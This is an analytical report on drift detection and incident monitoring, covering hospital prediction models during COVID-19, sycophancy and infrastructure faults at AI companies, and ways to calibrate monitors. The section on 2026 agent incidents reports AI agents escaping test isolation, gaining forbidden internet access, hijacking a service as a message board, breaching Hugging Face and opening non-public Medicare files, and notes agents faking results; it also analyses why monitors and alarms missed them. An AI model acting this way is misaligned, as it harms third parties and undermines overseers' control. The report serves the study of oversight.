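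Kumar and colleagues recommend recalibrating the threshold for each new system. That takes successful runs of the new system, and the operator has none right after an unannounced update. Even if no successful run raises an alarm, the operator needs at least 29 of them to set a threshold with this method under a 10 percent false-alarm budget, and 299 under a 1 percent budget. Until then, the operator has to rely on the old threshold without knowing its false-alarm rate on the new system, unless it could run the new system in parallel before the switch.

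## Hospital prediction models during the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the patients in hospitals within a few weeks, while the prediction models in use there stayed the same. Researchers treat its start as a natural experiment, an event they didn't arrange but can study like an experiment, because they know roughly when it began and it affected many deployed models at once. The models were mostly small statistical ones that used health records or X-rays, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but how their readings misled people is still relevant.

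Many of these models send warnings about patients, called "alerts" below. An "alarm" is a monitor's warning about the model. A hospital's monitor can track the number of alerts.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The Epic Sepsis Model, supplied by a maker of hospital record software, scores each patient's risk of developing it from 0 to 100. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached the threshold of 6, at most once per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case.

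Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, largely because hospitals cancelled planned operations. But alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

The last two columns of the table show what a simple monitor would have measured, based on the weekly figures. They give the number of standard deviations by which the share of patients with an alert exceeded its baseline mean. The frozen baseline is the eight weeks before the first case, and the rolling baseline is the four weeks before each reading.

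| Days after first case (start of week) | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert | Score, frozen baseline | Score, rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 14.3 | 7.4 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 32.0 | 1.8 |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 32.5 | 1.0 |

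With a threshold of three standard deviations, both monitors raise an alarm on the real hospital data in the week that starts on day 7. Only three weeks later, from day 28, the rolling monitor stops raising an alarm because of baseline contamination, just as the share of patients with an alert approaches its peak.

Monitoring the total number of alerts would have been slower. In the week from day 7, the total was normal because the fall in patient numbers offset the rise in the share. A week later, it was 2.9 standard deviations above its mean, just below the alarm threshold, so the first alarm would have come in the week from day 21.

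These delays would probably be longer at a single hospital. An average over 24 hospitals is smoother than any one hospital's readings, and Wong and colleagues found that the share changed much less consistently in small hospitals than in large ones.

### Sicker patients or a failing model

The drop in patient numbers explains part of the increase. If none of the 3,525 absent patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would be spread over 6,634 patients, raising the share of patients with alerts from 9 to 14 percent. This doesn't explain the rise from 14 to 21 percent, or any of the increase in the number of alerts. More of the patients in hospital must have had high scores, either because they were sicker or because the model was wrong about them more often.

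A later evaluation of a sepsis model shows how different these two cases can be. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), 3.3 percent of hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model flagged 62 percent of these and 12.4 percent of the others, so about 14 percent of all hospitalisations had an alert. Two different changes could raise that figure to 21 percent:

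- Sepsis becomes more common, affecting 17 percent of hospitalisations, and the model's error rates stay the same. About half of the alerts are then correct.
- Sepsis stays as common as before, but the model flags 19.6 percent of the patients without it. Only about one alert in ten is then correct.

A hospital can tell these apart by comparing patients with similar scores before and after the change. It needs to know which patients developed sepsis in each period, including those who had no alert. If 15 percent of patients with a score of 10 developed sepsis in both periods, the score still corresponds to the same risk and the patients are sicker. If the figure fell to 5 percent, the model is overestimating the risk. Both can happen at once, for instance if sepsis became more common but the score became less informative. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so we can't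 tell from their data which happened.

The hospital must also decide what counts as sepsis, because COVID-19 can cause it without any bacterial infection. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis caused by the virus in 28.2 percent of hospitalisations with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. An alert about such a patient is correct if the model is meant to detect any sepsis, but false if it is meant to detect patients who need antibiotics. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong treatment.

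### The University of Michigan switches off its alerts

The University of Michigan, one of the four health systems, paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The warning came from nurses, who reported getting too many alerts. Based on the pooled figures above, a weekly chart of the share of patients with an alert would have raised an alarm at the end of the second week and might have given the hospital one or two weeks' notice.

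In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the alerts as "spurious". They write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so it no longer matched the model's training data. This is a plausible account of a change in P(Y | X), and one of the letter's authors chaired the committee that made the decision. But the letter includes no data on how many alerts were false.

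Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who co-wrote both the letter and the study by Wong and colleagues, later gave a more cautious account. *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek's article on the university's website, reports his view that sicker patients and a worse model could both have contributed. He also acknowledges that the study did not measure alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding when they get too many alerts.

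Pausing may have been right under either explanation, because even accurate alerts are of little use if nobody has time to respond to them. The nurses' reports were good evidence that staff lacked the time, but much weaker evidence that the model had become less accurate.

It is also unclear how much the pause harmed patients. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, so pausing it may have done little harm. A baseline from those years would have captured the model's normal performance, which was poor. However, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that the risk of death was 19 percent lower with a sepsis alert system than without one. The analysis covered many different systems, all in emergency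 departments, so its result may not apply to this model on ordinary wards.

### Chest X-rays and stable accuracy

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, had labels for their images. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that predicts 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They compared four ways of noticing a change:

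- tracking the model's accuracy, mainly by its AUC averaged over the findings
- comparing the images themselves, after a neural network had compressed each into 512 numbers
- comparing the model's 14 outputs for each image
- comparing the images and outputs together

The last three use maximum mean discrepancy and need no labels.

The AUC hardly changed during the first wave, but the combined detector picked up both the start of the pandemic and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. Kore and colleagues report only the combined detector's results for the real pandemic, so it isn't clear whether the images or the outputs alone would have been enough. When they artificially changed the mix of patients, the outputs alone worked almost as well as the combination.

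Some of the delay came from the detector's design. Each window held 500 images from about 30 days, so ten days into the wave, most images in the current window still predated it. The reference window also moved forward. Once it contained images from the first wave, a return to normal would have looked like a new change, which may be why the detector reacted to the end of the wave.

Detection depended heavily on sample size. When Kore and colleagues gradually raised the share of male patients, a test with 4,000 images became significant after an increase of 40 percent, while a test with 500 never came close to significance. Windows of 500 were enough to detect the pandemic only because it changed the images much more than the added male patients did. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 images. Sensitivity also varied between age groups. Adding 5 percent more patients aged 18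 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30 percent.

Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for drift. But the model ranked patients about as well as before, so an operator looking for faults could equally conclude that the drift was harmless and the alarm was false.

However, a stable AUC is not strong evidence that nothing went wrong. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC couldn't measure how well the model recognised it. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected that software too. AUC also doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are accurate. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of acute kidney injury models that kept ranking patients well for nine years while their risk estimates became less accurate.

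Correct labels can still produce a misleading error rate if the hospital samples them badly. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital where 90 percent of patients are men checks 90 alerts about men and ten about women each month. It finds seven false alerts among the men and two among the women, or 9 percent in total. If the population changes to 90 percent women and the hospital keeps its old quotas, it will still measure a false alert rate of 9 percent when the true rate is about 19 percent.

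Whether a monitor detects a change can also depend on the time window. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to test a monitor for a model that predicts death within two weeks. They detected no change when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but with a 14-day window they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. The longer comparison probably diluted a few unusual weeks with more ordinary ones.

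Subasri and colleagues simulated monitoring on old records rather than testing it live. They also report that retraining the model after each alarm raised its AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. This is hard to believe because AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model's AUC would have been at most 0.56, barely better than chance. The paper reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for most groups of patients.

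### An emergency department in Southampton

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied a model that predicts whether an emergency department patient will be admitted to hospital. They trained it on 40,309 visits to Southampton General Hospital in England, then tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the pandemic and 4,726 from during it. Its AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. No fall was statistically detectable in the first few weeks of the pandemic, although visits had already dropped and the patients who still came were older and more often needed admission.

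Precision, the share of predicted admissions that were correct, even improved on average because admissions had become more common. For example, a hypothetical model that detects 75 percent of admissions and wrongly flags 20 percent of the patients who go home has a precision of 62 percent when 30 percent of patients need admission. If 50 percent need admission, its precision rises to 75 percent, even if it gets worse and wrongly flags 25 percent of those who go home. When Duckworth and colleagues held the detection rate at 75 percent, the model did flag more patients who then went home.

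Precision can also fall. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (2023), a study of deaths after surgery at a single hospital, found that AUC barely changed for some models, while the trade-off between precision and detection became drastically worse. This result is less certain because only about 1 percent of patients died and the hospital had few patients during the first wave.

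Duckworth and colleagues propose monitoring how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. The contribution of breathing rate peaked in March 2020, but also in December 2019, possibly because of flu. A monitor based on it might have raised an alarm every winter. Such a monitor could still help a hospital detect outbreaks, but it would be less useful for detecting only whether the model is failing.

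### Fewer alerts and a constant number of alerts

At least one model produced fewer alerts during the pandemic. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) examined a model that clinicians were using to identify patients who might benefit from discussing end-of-life care. The model flagged the patient as high-risk at 34.7 percent of appointments before the pandemic and 28.2 percent in the second half of 2020. Overall mortality was similar, but the model missed a larger share of the patients who died. Changes in how often patients used health care may have contributed. A hospital that checked only for a sharp rise in alerts, like the one at Michigan, would not have noticed this problem.

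In other systems, the number of alerts is fixed. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model that estimates each veteran's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, then ranks more than 5 million veterans by risk. Several of its offices treat the top 10 percent as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model to records from 2016 to 2020. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

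| Date of score | Share flagged | Share of flags that were correct | Veterans hospitalised or dead within 90 days | Share of these flagged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 10% | 18% | 3.8% | 48% |
| December 2018 | 10% | 18% | 3.9% | 47% |
| December 2019 | 10% | 16% | 3.1% | 50% |
| December 2020 | 10% | 14% | 3.0% | 48% |

A monitor that tracked the share flagged would have shown 10 percent every year, while false positives rose by about 18,000 between the first and last rows of the table.

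Kolla and colleagues describe this as a decline in the model's performance, but the model detected about the same share of at-risk veterans throughout. If it had detected exactly 48 percent in both 2016 and 2020, the fall in hospitalisations and deaths would by itself have lowered the share of flags that were correct from 18 to 14 percent. The study also found large changes in several inputs, such as the number of office visits, but retraining the model without those inputs did not reduce the drift. This fits the explanation that the drift came from the fall in hospitalisations and deaths.

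The pandemic's role is also uncertain. The largest fall in hospitalisations and deaths, from 3.9 to 3.1 percent, came in the 90 days after the December 2019 scores. American hospitals began cancelling routine care around the middle of March 2020, so the pandemic overlapped with only the last two or three weeks of that period. For the pandemic alone to explain a fall of a fifth, hospitalisations and deaths would have had to stop almost completely in those weeks. Something else probably contributed, perhaps a change in record-keeping.

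### Live monitoring since the pandemic

Monitoring has become more common since 2020, but many hospitals still do little of it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, cites a national sample in which 58.1 percent of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those that did had no continuous drift detection. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for post-deployment monitoring.

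The October 2026 review describes a diagnostic model for COVID-19 whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. *State of the AI* (2026) describes a radiology group that began systematic monitoring of its own algorithms in the spring of 2024, with a separate plan for each. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) tests a shared monitoring service for several hospitals, but only in simulation.

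The studies by Kolla and colleagues and by Subasri and colleagues are the most detailed recent ones, but neither measures how well a live monitor works, such as how often it raises false alarms or misses changes. Kolla and colleagues counted the prediction model's own false positives and missed patients. They also measured an effect on a quality statistic, the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. A co-author told the HMP Global Learning Network that false positives among the high-risk veterans in palliative care had risen from 61 to 69 percent. This makes the statistic less meaningful, but it doesn't show that any patient was worse off, since palliative care can also help people who are not about to die. Subasri and colleagues measured the accuracy of a simulated model and had no data on whether patients would have benefited from an alarm.

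### The limits of before-and-after comparison

A before-and-after comparison can show that a reading changed, by how much, and how soon after a known event. This evidence is strong for the sepsis alerts, because the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 percent for eight weeks and then more than doubled.

Explaining why the reading changed is much harder, because in March 2020 hospitals cancelled operations, admitted patients with a new disease, changed how they recorded symptoms and reassigned staff, all within a few weeks. Duckworth and colleagues note that the Southampton records at first had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". A model can do worse on such records even if the relationship between illness and admission has not changed. Hospitals that the virus reached later would be an imperfect comparison group, because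 many of them cancelled operations before their first case.

The pandemic is also a poor test of a monitor's sensitivity, because few abrupt changes are as large. In the Toronto data, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, in February 2015. The monitor detected no change. Without a measured effect on the model's accuracy, it is unclear whether the monitor missed anything important.

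Estimating a monitor's false-alarm rate requires long periods in which nothing happens, and the eight quiet weeks in the sepsis data are far too few. A monitor that averages one false alarm a year would raise none in eight weeks about 86 percent of the time, so those weeks could hardly distinguish it from a monitor that averages one every seven years.

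## What company incident reports show about missed and late signals

A company that runs an AI service can look up what it changed and when, so it can often find out what made the system worse, which the hospital researchers mostly could not. But companies choose which incidents to write about, and outsiders can rarely check their accounts.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the old version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

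The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that a model learns to raise during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the evidence before release was favourable. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The unfavourable evidence came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although their main concern was its tone and style.

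OpenAI launched the update because the test users liked it, and now says this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' views.

The A/B test deserved less weight than it got, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings and the new version had learned partly from such ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on this test, as would one that had become more helpful, so a good result could hardly show which had happened. OpenAI doesn't make this connection explicitly, though it does say that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

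Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and test users approve of 80 percent of faulty and good updates alike. Their approval then leaves the probability of a fault at 10 percent. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the good ones. Their unease raises the probability to 36 percent, even though it is subjective and comes from only a few people.

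OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it doesn't report how often testers had doubts about them or how often the doubts were justified. If testers complained about every update, ignoring them in April 2025 was more reasonable than it now looks.

After the launch, OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem. It says early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, revealed it, and mentions no automated alarm. Three days is short compared with the other cases below, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good.

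### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

A service can also get worse while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run Claude, the company's family of language models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Known reach | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
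| Corrupted output | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, share not given | 2 September |
| Token selection error | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3, share not given | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

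Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. The fix came 30 days after the error began and did not reach every platform until mid-September.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the degradation that users reported. The company says this was because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after one.

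Noise makes a fault hard to detect when it affects few requests. Suppose a severe fault lowers Claude's accuracy on test questions from 80 percent to 60 percent when requests reach the wrong servers. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls from 80 to 79.84 percent, and a test at the 5 percent level would need about 490,000 questions to detect the drop four times out of five. If 16 percent are misrouted, accuracy falls to 76.8 percent and about 1,200 questions are enough. A few dozen questions sent directly to the wrong servers would reveal the fault, but only to someone who already suspected those servers.

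Adding questions to an evaluation doesn't help if it never passes through the faulty part of the system. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its evaluations bypassed the normal routing, but it has promised to run evaluations continuously on production systems to catch such errors.

The share of requests also understates how many people had a problem. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If errors were random, even a constant rate of 0.8 percent would give someone who sends 45 messages a 30 percent chance of this. The actual errors were clustered. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users had much worse service than others.

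On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic between servers sharply increased the number of misrouted requests. Complaints spiked that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change, which seemed routine. Users had already been complaining about the same error for 24 days, so most of the data in a 28-day rolling baseline of complaints would have come from days affected by the error. Anthropic doesn't report what baseline it used, if any.

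The mixture of symptoms made the diagnosis harder because no single cause explained all of them. The routing error did not explain the Thai characters, and the changes of late August did not explain the complaints from early August. Many users had no problems at all. Anthropic writes that the overall picture looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

The token selection error was especially hard to diagnose. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the error could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Failing to reproduce the error was therefore only weak evidence that a model was unaffected. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status log, added Opus 3 to the affected models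 on 12 September, eight days after the fix for Haiku 3.5. Engineers never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4, but they sensibly reversed the change there too, since doing so had little downside.

Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those users haven't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the replies people were complaining about. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations, added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment, and promised better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

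### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced complaints to three separate changes. This time the faults were in Claude Code and two related products, and they did not affect the interface that other companies use to reach the models. The better evaluations promised in 2025 may therefore have worked on the part of the system they covered.

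In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made Claude Code appear frozen. Its evaluations had correctly shown that intelligence would drop slightly, and that waiting times would be much shorter. But users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days. Either the evaluations underestimated the loss or users cared about it more than Anthropic had assumed. In both cases, a better alarm would have made little difference, because the company already knew that quality had fallen.

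The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude gradually lost the record of why it had done things. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Because of two unrelated experiments, engineers who tried to reproduce the bug also had trouble seeing it. An automated test that runs without a break of more than an hour would never trigger it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the change.

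The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline on the chosen evaluations. When the company later ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the instructions one at a time, it found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

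Four days is a short delay, but the investigation had been running since early March and was already looking for causes. The 3 percent figure is also less conclusive than it seems, because Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many questions each contained. If a model gets 80 percent of 500 questions right and each answer varies independently, a second run of the same model scores at least 3 points lower about one time in eight. With a dozen evaluations, at least one such drop would be likely even if nothing had changed. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models declined on the same evaluation. Removing the instruction had almost no downside, though, so the company didn't need strong evidence to do it.

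As in 2025, each change affected different users at different times, and the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on a broad set of evaluations for each model. It will also introduce risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the exact public version.

### Detecting the agent incidents of 2026

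From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible.

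OpenAI's accounts do describe the alarms and how staff responded to them. The table combines OpenAI's 26 August technical report with its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incidents were unaware of the message exchange or its significance |
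| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network | Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alarm followed the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July |
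| 19 July | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began to stop the tests five and a half hours later and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The timeline better supports the claim that OpenAI failed to act on the signs than the claim that it missed them. The 27 June alarm, two weeks before the attack, was correct. Staff investigated it, identified the agents responsible, and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. A week later, the leaders in charge of the next incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

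OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call team let the test continue. The team may have expected alarms, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. A security alarm during such a test is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than the same alarm on an ordinary office network. If the team reasoned this way, its mistake was to treat the test as a sufficient explanation when the agents were also doing things the test did not require.

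Staff did more on 5 July. They took the service offline, blocked the weakness they had found and rebuilt the system, which also erased the agents' messages. But by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. OpenAI's timeline shows no further alarm until 19 July, more than eight days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems.

Later activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alarm on 19 July, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the events that led to the breach. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Responders linked the agents to the breach on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Without the activity on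 19 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face was faster, cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after the first extraction of data. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face's monitor uses language models to sort security records into significant and routine events, and that a combination of several significant events revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face may have had the easier task, because nobody was supposed to be attacking its production systems, whereas OpenAI had asked its agents to practise attacks.

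OpenAI also uses monitors that read a model's reasoning trace, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI writes that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The alarm of 27 June came much earlier and the tests continued, so another alarm would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently. OpenAI has since extended trace monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and it has tightened its rules for escalation.

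Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for an independent investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why, but not the alarms. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for how its staff read the alarms.

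Another incident took much longer to discover. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. The table of key events in OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face does not list this case, and METR's investigation did not cover it, so neither report shows whether a monitor raised an alarm in June.

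### What case reports leave out

These reports are good evidence that an A/B test can favour a harmful update, that three small faults can look like random noise, and that staff can investigate a correct alarm and let the activity continue. Because the reports are a selected sample, they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen.

Companies tend to publish an incident report when many users have complained or another company has already disclosed the damage. They usually don't publish one when a monitor detects a bad update and engineers withdraw it within hours, and harm that nobody notices doesn't get reported either. This selection is part of the reason users or outsiders played an important part in nearly all of the cases above, so the cases don't show that users are generally better than monitors at detecting problems.

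The reports also lack the counts needed to judge the people who read the alarms. Suppose one security team dismissed 300 network-scanning alarms in a quarter, one of which was serious, and another team dismissed two, one of which was serious. The first team may have been doing its job well, while the second needs to change its methods, but a report on the one serious alarm would look the same for both. OpenAI does not say how many similar alarms its staff had correctly dismissed before 27 June. Neither company reports how many harmful changes its monitors caught in time.

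Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows about the attack can search the records for signs of it and will usually find some, but the staff on duty in June saw the same signs among everything else that happened that week. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but writes "should have" in its summary from the same day.

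Tests of new monitors on old incidents are also limited evidence of reliability. OpenAI used its knowledge of an incident to improve its trace monitors, then tested them on records of the same incident, so their success is unsurprising. Anthropic similarly tested an automated reviewer on the code changes behind the 26 March bug. With enough context, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. Neither company reports how often the same tools raise alarms on harmless records or code, so these results don't show whether the tools can distinguish real problems from harmless cases.

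Outside investigators can reduce some of these problems, but they depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information, although METR says its report mentions every important removal. METR also acknowledges a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid. Its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

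METR now wants companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A larger collection would make it easier to see which failures recur. To calculate rates, researchers would also need to know how many agent runs had no incident and how many alarms those runs produced.

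## Ways to check and correct a monitor, and how well they are tested

In a null-calibration control, the operator runs the deployed monitor, with its real threshold and window, on data known to contain no change and counts the alarms, all of which are false. This would supply the rate of alarms on harmless records, which is missing from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their new monitors.

### Is the monitor or the system at fault?

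For a null-calibration control, the support company could repeatedly split last month's conversations at random into two halves, using one as the reference and the other as current data. This measures the false alarms caused by sampling noise, but not those caused by the weekly cycle, because a random split spreads the Sundays over both halves. To count those too, the company has to run the monitor through a quiet period in the original order. Quiet periods are short, so the estimate is imprecise. If the monitor raises no alarm in 60 quiet days, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.9 percent a day (the upper 95 percent confidence limit), or about 18 false alarms a year.

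Experiments such as Chen and colleagues' repeated runs of GPT-3.5 support using the control. The control needs data that the operator did not use to set the threshold, because in Oda's tests WATCH still raised false alarms on fresh streams after it had been calibrated to raise none.

A monitor that raises no false alarms may also detect nothing. The operator can test this by inserting faults of known size. The company could take recorded days and turn some ordinary replies into refusals until the rate rises by 0.4 points, which is one standard deviation. A correctly set CUSUM chart should then raise an alarm after about ten days on average. If the average is 38 days, the baseline mean may be half a standard deviation too high. The company needs many such trials, because 18 detections in 20 trials give a 95 percent confidence interval of 68 to 99 percent for the detection rate. It should insert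 the faults into a copy of the monitor's data, where they can't reach customers or a rolling baseline.

Researchers have used this method extensively offline, because benchmarks of drift detectors rely on it. But the result holds only for faults like the ones inserted. For example, a company that inserts refusals does not learn whether its monitor would notice wrong return deadlines.

Replay separates a change in the system from a change in its inputs. The company sends stored messages through the old model and the new one, and does the same with recent messages. Suppose it gets these refusal rates:

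| | Last month's messages | This week's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 2% |
| New model | 6% | 6% |

The change of model caused the change in the refusal rate, because the rate differs between the rows and not between the columns. If the old model had also refused 6 percent of this week's messages, and both models had refused 2 percent of last month's, the cause would be a change in the customers' questions. Anchor items similarly help show whether a change in the judge is the cause.

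Replay requires access to the old model, which a supplier may have withdrawn. It also works poorly for long conversations, since a customer's second message depends on the first reply. Anthropic used a similar comparison to find the harmful instruction in Claude Code, which provides some evidence from a live product.

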